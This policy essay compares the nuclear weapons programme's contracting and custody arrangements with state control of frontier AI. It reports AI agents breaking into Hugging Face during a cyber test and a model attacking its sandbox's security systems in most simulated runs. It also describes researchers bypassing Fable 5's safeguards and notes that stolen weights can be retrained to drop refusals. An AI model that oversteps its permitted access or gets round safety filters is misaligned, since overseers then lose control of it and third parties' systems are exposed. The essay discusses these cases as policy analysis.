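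The armed services were the only customer for the bombs but had no seat on the Commission. They told it what they needed through a Military Liaison Committee of officers and officials, which the Commission had to consult on the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs. If the committee disagreed with a Commission decision, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either of them could ask the President to make the final decision. The President also decided how much fissionable material to make each year and had to approve weapons production at least annually.

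The Act also made all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power secret by default. This "Restricted Data" stayed secret until the Commission decided that publication would do no harm, whereas information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The rule applied regardless of who had produced the data or paid for the research, so it could cover a private scientist's own work. People often call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Contractors could not give an employee access until the FBI had investigated that person and the Commission had approved. Inventions useful only for atomic weapons could no longer receive patents, and the government cancelled existing ones in return for compensation.

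### How the military got the bombs

At first the Commission held the finished weapons, although the President could order it to hand them over. The Department of Defense's *Statement by the Acting Secretary of Defense on Transfer of Custody* argued that the armed forces needed custody of the weapons in order to be ready and flexible, and objected to splitting responsibility for storage, maintenance and security between two agencies.

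The transfer of custody to the military took about ten years. In 1961 Sam Belk, a White House aide, circulated a short history of it written by the Commission. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* complained that the history was written to argue for keeping custody, but the presidential orders listed in the history are easy to follow. In 1950 the government moved some non-nuclear bomb parts to bases in Britain. These were useless without nuclear cores nearby, so in 1953 President Eisenhower authorised the transfer of an equal number of cores. By 1956 military officers could serve as the Commission's "custodians" and load complete weapons onto aircraft, which made the Commission's custody mainly a formality. The orders for 1960 and 1961 left the Commission with less than 10 per cent of the stockpile.

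The decision to use the weapons formally stayed with the President, but in the late 1950s Eisenhower authorized certain commanders in advance to use them in some emergencies. In other cases, the military could hold a weapon but not decide to use it, and this separation came to depend on soldiers obeying orders. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for weapons stationed with NATO forces, so that troops could not set them off without a code.

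### Los Alamos and Sandia

The University of California had managed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs, since 1943. It had also ended up running a branch at Albuquerque that assembled bombs. When members of the Commission inspected the weapons sites in 1946 and 1947, they found that the large stockpile of ready bombs they had expected did not exist. The branch needed factory management, and the university wanted to give it up because its regents held that an academic institution should not make ordnance in peacetime. The regents kept the contract for designing bombs at Los Alamos.

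In May 1949 Truman asked AT&T, the national telephone company, to take over the branch, which became Sandia Laboratory. Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history written for Sandia, describes how AT&T's president sought assurances that the contract would not count against the company in court. The suit continued, but a 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. The Pentagon became AT&T's ally in later antitrust battles. A department that relies on a contractor has a reason to protect it from other parts of the government.

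AT&T accepted no profit or fee for running the laboratory. General James McCormack of the Commission had wanted to pay a fee so that the Commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders", but he lost the argument. The contract required only "good industrial practice" and covered the company's liabilities even when its own staff were negligent. The government also owned the buildings and furniture. Sandia Corporation, the subsidiary that Western Electric set up to run the laboratory, had assets of $1,000, which it invested in savings bonds.

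On the first day of AT&T's contract, 14 of Sandia's 1,742 employees came from AT&T's companies. Because the contractor supplied only a few managers over a permanent workforce, it was fairly easy to replace. AT&T gave up the contract after 44 years, which surprised Sandia's managers, as the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab* reported. Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, took over in 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary followed in 2017. By 2019 the laboratory employed 12,920 people, according to Sandia Lab News' *Exceptional service in the national interest* (2019).

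The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and has since run it with partners. The current operator, Triad National Security, is a company the university formed with Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's weapons work, now oversees both laboratories. It sets their missions and budgets, reimburses the operators' allowable costs and pays them a fee that depends partly on a yearly performance rating. It can extend a contract or open it to competition.

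### The Rocky Flats plant

A fee tied to performance was meant to give officials the hold over contractors that McCormack had wanted, but it failed to do so at Rocky Flats, a plant 16 miles from Denver that made the plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran the site until 1975, when Rockwell International, an aerospace company, took over. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History* says that the contracts protected both companies from most financial risks and paid them a profit based on "subjective performance ratings".

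In 1959 staff found that drums were leaking radioactive waste onto an open field. Nobody admitted this publicly until 1970, when wind spread contaminated soil across the Denver area. Later, workers mixed waste with cement, stacked the blocks in a parking lot and left them for three years, until rain and melting snow washed the crumbling material into the ground. When the public asked about hazards, officials often refused to answer, saying the records were classified, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

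The supervising department knew about many of the problems. An internal memo from July 1986 called some of the waste facilities "patently illegal" and noted that the public had no idea how bad the site was. In May 1987 the department nevertheless gave Rockwell a bonus of about $8.6 million for "excellent" management, according to an FBI affidavit quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1989). Over three fiscal years Rockwell received $26.8 million in such awards, about 84 per cent of the maximum. *DOE's award fees at Rocky Flats*, a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the department's evaluations played down safety problems and gave more weight to production. Headquarters offices with important roles at the plant had not reviewed the evaluations.

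On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. They took 135 boxes of records from the plant and 49 from the department's offices in Albuquerque, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. The plant never made weapon parts again. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under hazardous-waste and water-pollution laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million, about $8 million less than its total bonuses for the three years in the audit.

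Prosecutors charged no individuals, and the settlement remains disputed. A grand jury that had heard from more than 600 people wanted to indict three department officials and five Rockwell employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. In its report, the jury accused the department and its contractors of an "on-going criminal enterprise" (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992), but the US attorney thought the evidence was too weak for charges, and the accusation never went to trial. A House subcommittee objected that government lawyers had blamed a "culture" at the department instead of the people responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Blasted for Curbs on Nuclear Plant Report* (1993). The Justice Department defended the settlement as an appropriate use of its discretion, and the judge who accepted it called it "just and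 fair".

Outside regulators had little power over the Energy Department, which owned the plant. The Justice Department held that one federal agency could not sue or fine another, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually had to negotiate with the Energy Department. The EPA could fine the contractor, but the Energy Department then reimbursed the contractor. GAO (1989) compared this practice with that of the Pentagon, which generally made contractors at its own factories pay their fines.

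| Hazardous-waste enforcement, April 1983 to March 1989 | Pentagon sites | Energy Department sites |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that led to charges | About one-third | One-third |
| Penalties assessed | 9 | 6 |
| Penalties settled | 6, for $888,000 | 2, for $295,000 |
| Who paid the settlements | Contractors | Energy Department, plus $528,639 in legal costs |

The auditors argued that reimbursement weakened the contractors' incentive to obey the law. That is plausible, but inspections led to charges about equally often in both departments. The sums were also small for companies of this size, so making Rockwell pay its own fines might have changed little while the department was paying millions of dollars to reward production.

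The department reformed its awards after the raid, with mixed results. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) found that the next contractor, EG&G, received a "good" overall rating and more than $1.7 million despite marginal safety performance. A 1995 contract with Kaiser-Hill, the company hired to clean up the site, worked better. It tied 85 per cent of the company's fee to measurable results. The department had once expected the cleanup to take 65 years and cost more than $36 billion. In 2000 it signed a new contract with Kaiser-Hill to finish by the end of 2006 for a further sum of nearly $4 billion, and the work ended in 2005. However, both sides can check whether a cleanup is finished, which is rarely true of research.

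### How well the comparison fits AI

The government was the only customer for plutonium in 1943, so DuPont gave up no other customers by making it, whereas frontier AI models already have many millions of civilian users. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 promised "just compensation" to private owners of fissionable material, which cost little because there were hardly any such owners. A similar law for AI would have to compensate the owners of some of the world's most valuable companies. The nuclear arrangement fits AI better where a capability has no civilian market and can be separated from the general model.

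Plutonium is also easier to control than a model. Making it took a site of about 600 square miles, and inspectors could count the product. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The Act let the Commission lend researchers small amounts of material and required it to recall the material from anyone who broke the rules. The holder of a model can similarly limit or cut off access sold through its own servers, but it cannot reliably recall weights after handing them over. The chips and electricity used for training are scarcer and easier to count than weights, so controls based on the nuclear programme would work best before a model exists.

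The Pentagon argued that it should hold nuclear bombs so that they would be ready for use, and it could make the same argument for AI models that have to work when a connection to a company's data centre fails. A plan to keep dangerous models with a civilian agency would face this pressure from the start. The agency would also lack a good equivalent of the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests.

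The difference in funding matters most when a contractor leaves. DuPont, like Anthropic, had other business and could refuse the government. But the state had paid for Hanford, so it kept the plant and the patents when DuPont left. Investors paid for Claude, and Anthropic can keep future versions if it leaves. If the Pentagon wants the security the government had at Hanford, it has to pay for something it can keep, such as a model it owns or a lasting licence to run one.

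Both sides of the current dispute can find support in this history. None of these contractors claimed a say over when or where the United States used its bombs, which helps the Pentagon's argument that suppliers should not set military policy. Anthropic can answer that DuPont and AT&T worked on state property for a single customer, and that the government accepted their right to decline. The 1946 Act also put the Commission and the armed services under the President, who could settle their disputes. No official had that authority over both the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026, and their disagreement went to court.

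Nuclear weapons contractors could work quickly, which weakens the objection that AI moves too fast for the comparison. DuPont accepted the plutonium project in December 1942, and Hanford's plutonium was in a bomb by August 1945. The government moved quickly because it was at war, paid every cost and left the engineering to the company. In later decades the work changed slowly. Rocky Flats made the same kind of part for 37 years, and Sandia still used its original contract after almost 40 years. An AI laboratory would have to replace its models and much of its hardware every few years, so it would need a loose contract like Sandia's and a budget that did not shrink in peacetime.

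A loose contract needs strong supervision, which Rocky Flats lacked. The officials who judged Rockwell's safety also needed its output, so they had a reason to overlook the problems they knew about. Secrecy kept the public from finding out, even though information about leaking drums would not have revealed a weapon design. These failures had little to do with the physics of plutonium, and a classified AI programme could repeat them if the office that wanted a model quickly also decided whether its contractor had tested and secured it properly. A separate inspectorate would need staff with security clearances, a legal right to enter the site and the ability to report directly to Congress. It would also need a say over the contractor's fee, because the Energy Department's 1986 memo did not stop Rockwell's bonus ten months later.

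## Deciding which AI capabilities are too sensitive for ordinary sale

In 1946 Congress could make all data on atomic weapons secret by default, because hardly anyone outside the government needed it. AI capabilities are much harder to separate. One set of weights holds many skills, and some of the dangerous ones are among the most useful to paying customers. Any plan to put the sensitive capabilities under state control and leave the rest to companies needs a test for telling the two apart.

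Software repair shows why useful and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to find it and work out what an intruder could do with it. The model often also writes code that exploits the flaw, to check that the repair holds. An attacker goes through the same steps but then breaks in instead of sending the program's maker a correction. Training a model to be bad at finding flaws would therefore also make it worse at repairing them.

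### Five possible tests

The computing power used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In comments on a draft report for the state, LawAI, a legal research institute, calls such thresholds an excellent first filter but recommends pairing them with tests of what a model can do. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before training ends, and small companies know that they fall below it. But the threshold misses small models that specialise in something dangerous. It also misses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers and gains some of its ability with much less computing power. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude.

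Measured capability is closer to what officials worry about, and testing for it can identify a dangerous model of any size or origin. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

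However, capability tests come late because they can be run only after a model has been built. A low score may also mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. Tests also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws.

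The state sometimes has a clear claim to control a model because of its training data. If a company trains a model on classified intelligence reports, the reports already belong to the government and the model may repeat them. A military version of an ordinary model could therefore need state control even if it were no more capable than the original. But regulators who looked only at training data would miss skills that a model picks up from general learning. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its strongest models did better than specialised protein models, although the company had not explicitly trained them for the task and an inspector reading a list of their training data would have had little reason to expect the skill. The company warns that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

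A government could instead judge a system by its intended application, as it does when it treats a missile differently from a lorry. This works for a targeting system or a program written to sabotage a power station. It works poorly for a general model, because the maker does not know what each customer will do with it, and customers can lie or change their minds. Intended application is a better basis for usage restrictions in individual contracts.

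Finally, a company can draw the line between two versions of the same model. It sells everyone a version with refusals and filters, and gives approved customers a version with some of those safeguards removed. The company has to train only one model, and it can adjust the filters at any time. But both versions share the same weights, so anyone who stole the public version's weights would have the model without its filters, and a user who tricked the filters could use some of the restricted abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose this approach in 2026.

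### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to about 50 organisations but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's maker, in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic wanted the companies that maintain important software to repair it before attackers had a similar tool. By June about 200 organisations had access through this programme, Project Glasswing, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. They included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

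On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, which are filters that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request they flag. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that Fable 5 otherwise performed about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic could also lift the safeguards one subject at a time. Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards, and a planned programme for medical researchers would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones.

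Only the last of the five tests fully separates the two products:

| Test | Result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The same, because they share one underlying model |
| Measured capability | The same for the bare model; different if testers leave the filters on |
| Training data | The same |
| Intended application | General use for Fable 5; defensive security work for Mythos 5 |
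| Safeguards removed | None for Fable 5; the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 |

Three days after the release, the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

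Officials had good reason to take the report seriously because only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A complete bypass would have given anyone with an account a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale. Anthropic replied that this bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others could repeat them because many of the models were already on the market.

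The evidence on more serious bypasses is less reassuring. Security researchers tested Fable 5 for over 1,000 hours before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says no developer can fully prevent such tricks, and that the government's standard would stop almost all new releases if officials applied it to every company.

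Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after the government lifted its controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because it went to a small group of approved users, and the government cared as much about who had the model as about what it could do.

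Less is publicly known about the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's abilities in the spring, according to ABC17 News. When Emil Michael described Mythos on 1 May as a national security matter separate from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had access to the early version, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Other press reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. Anthropic said it deployed Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government", which confirms official involvement in the release but not that any agency used the model for military or intelligence work.

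### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar split two months later. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it rated the model "Critical". Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at that level.

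The rating was based partly on experiments against real software. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep web content away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In a separate experiment, Astra combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

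OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version has stronger restrictions. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreak attempts, it refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to stop the rest, and warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, while a task run through the company's programming interface stops.

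OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had commercial reasons to be lenient, but it gave its own product the highest risk rating and delayed it, so the process was more than a formality. The company also knew more about the model than any outsider. A state that wanted to set the threshold itself would need staff who could repeat these tests and enough access to the model to run them.

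Rules that apply only when a capability is sold would also miss its use inside the company that developed it. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part, and OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, had warned that developers would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never put them on the market. They examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read to cover internal use, because "deploy" can mean more than a public or commercial release.

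The break-in also points to a danger that customer checks cannot remove, because no customer asked for the attack. OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model could either solve a very hard task or attack the surrounding security systems. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the security systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. If state control is to prevent this kind of accident, it has to begin when a company first runs a model.

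### The government's part

Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, two months before the government had a formal process for such cases. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created one. It directs several agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier draft) before they release the model to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, but the order gives no criteria for the choice. The order also states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or approval.

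Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. They may not learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company cannot see or contest the test that puts it in the covered category. The government's best answer is that a public test would show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models to pass it.

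People disagree about how voluntary the system is. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the President could not lawfully have made approval compulsory without an existing or new statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June supports that criticism. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, OpenAI agreed to it under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Two weeks earlier, the action against Fable 5 had shown that officials could also stop a product outside the voluntary framework.

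Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements that let the Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI until recently, test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Officials do not block releases under these agreements, though their reviews could affect the timing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

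The companies' accounts of the two 2026 cases are incomplete. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extremely strong, but it does not say whether CAISI ran the first test before the model went on sale. OpenAI's September post on Astra mentions outside testers without naming any government agency. In August OpenAI promised to work with governments and safety institutes on the release of models like Astra, and its agreement with CAISI makes some official testing likely.

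Outsiders can check little of this. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The government had still not published it by 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asks about reports that CAISI had been instructed to stop publishing its test results.

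OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they want firmer rules. In June, OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, if the law guards against favouritism. Rozenshtein, a law professor, contrasts Amodei's proposal with the June action against Anthropic, which he describes as an export letter without a standard, based on disputed technical facts. Large companies may also gain from compulsory tests because they can afford them more easily than small rivals. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) published the text of a bill on testing frontier models before public release.

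### Taking over only the dangerous part

Mythos and Fable are releases of the same model with the same weights, but Mythos is less restricted. If the government seized Mythos and let Anthropic go on selling Fable, Anthropic would still need those weights on its servers. The state could have sole authority to use the model without its cyber safeguards, but it would not have the only copy, so it would have to guard Anthropic's data centres as carefully as its own.

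Exclusive use by the state would be harmful too. Apple, Microsoft and the other Glasswing partners need the unrestricted cyber abilities to repair software that hundreds of millions of people use. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and a government monopoly would work against that policy. The government can limit a model's use to approved defenders without owning the model, as it did when Mythos 5 returned in June.

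The state could reserve things that are easier to separate from a commercial model, such as versions trained on classified data, software built for a particular attack, and the plans and results of its own operations. It could also keep a discovery secret while the model that made it stays on sale. For example, the White House cyber office, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement on 2 December that American companies had told the government about AI discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies said there was no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the systems affected.

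The state can take over particular products and secrets, but it cannot take a dangerous skill out of a general model and leave the company with the rest. A classified programme for cyber weapons could work within this limit by starting from a commercial model and keeping what it added. The company's next public model could still have much of the same underlying skill.

### How long a line lasts

Any restriction on American companies also becomes less effective when another developer publishes a model with similar abilities that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is more than a year old and relies on general benchmarks, so the gap could be longer for difficult cyberattacks. In June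 2026, The Decoder still judged that Chinese open models were not far behind.

In its investigation of the Amazon report, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration. This shows that the government had suspended an American product over work that a freely available model could also do. The tasks were routine, so the result does not show that Kimi could match Mythos at its best.

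If an equivalent open model appears three months after a closed one is ready, a full 30-day government review keeps other trusted partners from starting repairs for a third of that time. The review may still be worthwhile if the NSA finds serious flaws and passes them on quickly. But the White House has left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The programme therefore omits the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

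The agencies behind the December statement expect advanced capabilities to spread to criminals and hostile states, and they want companies to strengthen their systems first. Restricting sales to give companies that time is a realistic aim. Tools that depend on classified data could stay secret for longer, since other developers cannot rebuild them from public material. For skills that come from general training, the government would have to review its list of restricted capabilities every few months and remove whatever open models can already do. LawAI recommends regular reviews and a designated official with the expertise to update the definitions. Without these measures, American companies could be barred from selling abilities that a foreign competitor gives away.

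## What the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies require

Congress has not reserved any AI capabilities for the state, so the Pentagon and its suppliers divide the work by contract. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, calls this "regulation by contract". She argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that such deals increasingly set the rules for military AI and may be badly suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also chose unusually flexible agreements with its main AI suppliers, in which the two sides negotiate many terms that regulations would normally fix.

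### Other transaction agreements

Most defence purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation and a defence supplement to it, which prescribe clauses on matters such as accounting, disputes and rights in the product. An other transaction agreement falls outside both. The name dates from 1958, when Congress let the new space agency, NASA, use contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". Congress later gave the Pentagon similar powers. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces, lets the Pentagon use these agreements for prototypes. A prototype can be a new military use of a commercial product, so a company can base one on a model it already sells.

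To attract newcomers, the law usually requires at least one nontraditional contractor to play a significant part. A nontraditional contractor is roughly a company that has not worked under the government's full cost-accounting rules for defence contracts in the past year. Without such participation, an agreement can still qualify if other parties pay a third of the cost or a senior official certifies exceptional circumstances. Companies of any size can count as nontraditional. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as one with a large business, significant nontraditional participation and an exemption from the accounting standards.

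An ordinary contract obliges the company to keep working during a dispute, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an analysis for business lawyers. Under an other transaction agreement, the company has that duty only if it agreed to it in negotiations. Google had an ordinary contract for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the work, but Trope thinks it probably had no right to do so. Google continued the work but declined to seek a follow-on contract. It later won other defence work, including a project to detect corrosion on Navy ships.

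A prototype can lead to a much larger order. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give that company a production award without a new competition. In 2018 Congress's auditors found that the Army had wrongly made a production award to REAN Cloud before the company had finished its prototype. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed, so OpenAI may be able to receive a production award this way.

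However, the Pentagon may hardly need a production award for software, because an AI company can serve more users with the same model if it has enough computing power, whereas an aircraft maker has to build a production line to turn a prototype into a fleet. According to Biddle, the Pentagon gained permission in February 2026 to use OpenAI's models across its classified networks through a new version of the prototype agreement.

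### The four awards of 2025

OpenAI's agreement began in June 2025, a month before the CDAO announced all four awards. According to HigherGov, the Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 per cent of the $200 million ceiling. By the end of March 2026, the recorded value had risen by one dollar, although the agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, separate jobs that the Pentagon funds as needed. This would explain a small first commitment. The records may also be incomplete. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. He adds that a security researcher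 inserted false $1 entries for OpenAI into official databases.

Poulson's main discovery was a separate agreement between OpenAI and Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. HigherGov lists it as "AI platform training", worth $3.5 million over one year from October 2025 and fully funded. According to public records, OpenAI earned more from this little-noticed training agreement than from its widely reported award.

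The companies described their tasks differently. OpenAI emphasised administration, such as helping service members and their families get health care and analysing purchasing data, along with cyber defence. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the company would work on semi-autonomous agents to take over mundane tasks. Anthropic said it would build prototypes on the Pentagon's own data and look for ways an adversary might misuse AI, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* reported that Google offered its AI chips, its Agentspace software for running agents, and a version of its cloud that works without an outside connection. The CDAO's announcement listed no task specific to xAI.

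The work went well beyond administration. The Pentagon's notice of the OpenAI award mentions "warfighting" before office work. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the military used Anthropic's technology under the same programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. The CDAO separately offered staff commercial models for general use through an Army system and several of the department's data platforms.

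### What each side provides

Much of what is known about the agreements comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The group also publishes the papers on its website. They cover the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, but censors blacked out many passages.

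All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information:

| The companies provide | The Pentagon may provide |
|---|---|
| Access to their best language models | Data sets for testing models on military tasks |
| Briefings on model performance and likely future uses | Briefings on military operations and threats |
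| Comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy | Its plans and strategies for adopting AI |
| Forecasts of the risks of coming models | |
| Engineers and policy experts for tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations | |

Google has extra duties to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on the responsible use of AI.

This exchange gives a supplier knowledge it could not get by selling subscriptions. If it knows which missions the Pentagon wants to automate, it can adapt its next product to them. It also advises the department on a strategy that will determine how much the department buys. Officials can compare advice from four competitors, which offers some protection against any one company's sales pitch. But all four gain if the Pentagon uses more frontier AI, so comparing their advice helps less in deciding whether to do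 so.

The risk forecasts raise a similar problem. The reason given for them in the contracts is that the companies have a clear view of the next wave of technology and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favoured risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. Independent assessors would avoid this conflict, but they would need access to unreleased models to match what the companies know. The Pentagon could request forecasts from both and compare them.

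The agreements also call for repeated refinement of the models for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that this wording casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later claimed to have placed on military use. The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, since an autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that sorts maintenance reports. It does show that Anthropic accepted work on autonomous systems in general, which is consistent with its stated objection to one kind, weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

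### Engineers inside the armed forces

OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026 lets the company place engineers inside the military to help government staff install and use its models. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run American operations in each region of the world. Shipbuilders and aircraft makers also send technicians to military bases, but an AI engineer may have more influence over how the product behaves, because small changes to a model's instructions or searchable data may change its answers.

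Engineers can also be a company's best source of information about how the military uses its model. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary that draws partly on private sources, thezvi says Anthropic's engineers helped install Claude Gov, the company's version for national security customers, and could monitor requests to it. thezvi does not know whether the contract guaranteed this access or the Pentagon merely tolerated it. A guarantee would matter if relations soured, because without one a commander could end the monitoring by asking the engineers to leave.

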